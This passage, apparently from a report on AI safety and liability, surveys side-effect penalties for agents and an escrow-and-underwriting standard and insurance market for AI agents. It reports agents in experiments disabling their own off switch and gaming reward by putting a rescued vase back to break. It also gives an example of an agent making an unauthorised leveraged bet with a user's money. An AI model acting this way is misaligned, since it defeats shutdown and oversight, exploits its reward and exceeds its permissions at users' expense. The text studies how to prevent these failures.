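The choice of baseline also affects behaviour, as two experiments with conveyor belts showed:

| Baseline | Behaviour it encouraged |
|---|---|
| The state at the start | The agent took a sushi dish off the belt before a diner could eat it, because eating it was irreversible |
| The state if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to break |
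| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither |

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, also has a weakness, since it does not penalize damage that doing nothing would have caused anyway. If a car on a winding road would crash whenever its driver did nothing, an agent driving it is not penalized for spilling coffee inside, because the crash would have spilled it too.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced that baseline together with a second measure, attainable utility preservation:

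penalty(a) = the sum, over every test goal i, of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still earn on goal i. The test goals can be random. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designer meant to specify. The agent maximises its task reward minus a multiple of this scaled penalty.

In five small grid worlds, an agent that planned with the attainable utility preservation penalty and a perfect model avoided every side effect. An ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off switch. An agent penalised by relative reachability also disabled the switch, because that measure counted only lost options and staying on loses none. Attainable utility preservation penalises gains as well, so the planning agent left the switch alone, but a version that learned without a model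 still disabled it.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended the method to larger simulated worlds and found that a single random test goal was enough to avoid many side effects. The exact form of relative reachability remained practical only in grid worlds, because it compares every pair of states. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt these ideas to language-model agents and replace the test goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models.

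Neither measure sets a limit on harm, since a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. If leaking a diagnosis leaves the agent able to do everything it could before, the penalty is zero. If the model also tracks what readers know, the leak counts, because the agent can't return to a state in which nobody has read the diagnosis. But it also can't return to a state in which nobody has read its thank-you note, so a measure that weighs all states equally can't distinguish the leak from the note.

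### The Agentic Risk Standard

If nobody can prevent a loss, the parties can agree in advance who will bear it. In April 2026 Hua and colleagues proposed the Agentic Risk Standard, an open-source set of rules for payments to AI agents. For a task such as making slides, the user risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow and pays the agent's provider once an evaluator accepts the work.

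Some tasks require the user to hand over other money before anyone can check the result. For these, the standard adds an underwriter, who accepts part of the risk for a premium:

1. The user and the provider sign an agreement that fixes the task, the deadline and what counts as failure.
2. The user puts the fee in escrow.
3. The underwriter estimates the chance of failure, quotes a premium and sets the collateral, a sum the provider must lock up.
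4. If both sides accept, the system releases the user's money to the agent.
5. After a covered failure, the user gets the fee back and reimbursement up to the policy's limit.

If the provider refuses to post collateral, the user can go ahead without cover, but only after explicitly accepting the risk.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars. The agent makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. In the simulation by Hua and colleagues, the underwriter's terms follow these formulas:

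collateral = k × amount

premium = p × (1 − k) × amount × (1 + loading)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, k is a share that rises with p along an S-shaped curve, and the loading is the underwriter's margin. Suppose p is 1%, the loading is 20% and the fee is $20. With the curve that reduced users' losses most in the simulation, k is about 13%. The collateral is then $1,301 and the premium $104:

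| | Exchange succeeds | $10,000 lost, with cover | $10,000 lost, no cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | −$124 | −$104 | −$10,000 |
| Provider | +$20 | −$1,301 | $0 |
| Underwriter | +$104 | −$8,595 | $0 |
| Total | $0 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

The cover reduces the user's loss from $10,000 to $104, but the total loss is the same. The user's protection also depends on the policy limit and the underwriter's ability to pay. If the agent's bet loses $15,000 and the limit is $10,000, the user still bears $5,000 of the loss.

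Money can't repair some harms. If the agent also sends the user's passport scan to a fake exchange, reimbursing the $10,000 doesn't make the scan private again. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy harm, defamation and psychological harm have no agreed price.

The simulation covered 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. Users bought cover if the loss they expected, based on a noisy record of 100 past jobs, was greater than the premium. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the amount rose. With no loading and perfect risk estimates, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 61%. With a loading of 100%, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs, and their average loss fell by 24%. Collateral also stopped some risky jobs from going ahead, which cut failures by 12% to 23%.

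These results overstate the benefit to users because the calculation of their losses leaves out the premiums they paid. With no loading, the underwriter ended with a balance of −$1,412. The formulas imply that it should break even on average, so this was bad luck, but an underwriter needs a margin to absorb such losses. When the underwriter missed every risk, cover was so cheap that users bought it for 82% of jobs, and the balance fell to −$67,483. High demand for cover can therefore be a sign that the underwriter is about to run out of money. The simulation's failure rates and behaviour were invented, so it provides no evidence about what real cover would cost.

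### Whether insurers will cover agents

Many businesses may already have some insurance against losses caused by AI agents without knowing it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from "silent coverage" in ordinary policies whose prices don't reflect the risk. Insurers are now withdrawing this coverage. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing to exclude AI risk. By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most customers hadn't checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Lyons expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean (*Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Agents also complicate cyber insurance,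 where payment depends on what counts as a hack (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026).

New companies are trying to fill the gap. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, plans to monitor a company's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million. Even if Harbor spent all of it on reimbursements, it could cover only a thousand failed exchanges like the one above.

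One obstacle is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $1 million, and will rarely get more than 20. If the failures all come from one defect in a shared model, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. Xu and colleagues show that adding more customers doesn't remove this risk. The concern is realistic because Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments.

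Trout and colleagues still think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they share incident data and agree on standards. Their corresponding author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and so has an interest in this market. They nevertheless recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the model providers for now.

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price only an agent with a defined role and bounded permissions, because a general-purpose agent doesn't produce comparable records. They also simulated a gate on 1,000 real runs by coding agents. The gate intervened when the expected saving exceeded the cost of a review or an isolated test, and it reduced the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Accurate premiums alone would have moved those losses to the insurer without reducing them. The researchers estimated the losses with written rules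 because no claims histories for AI agents were available.
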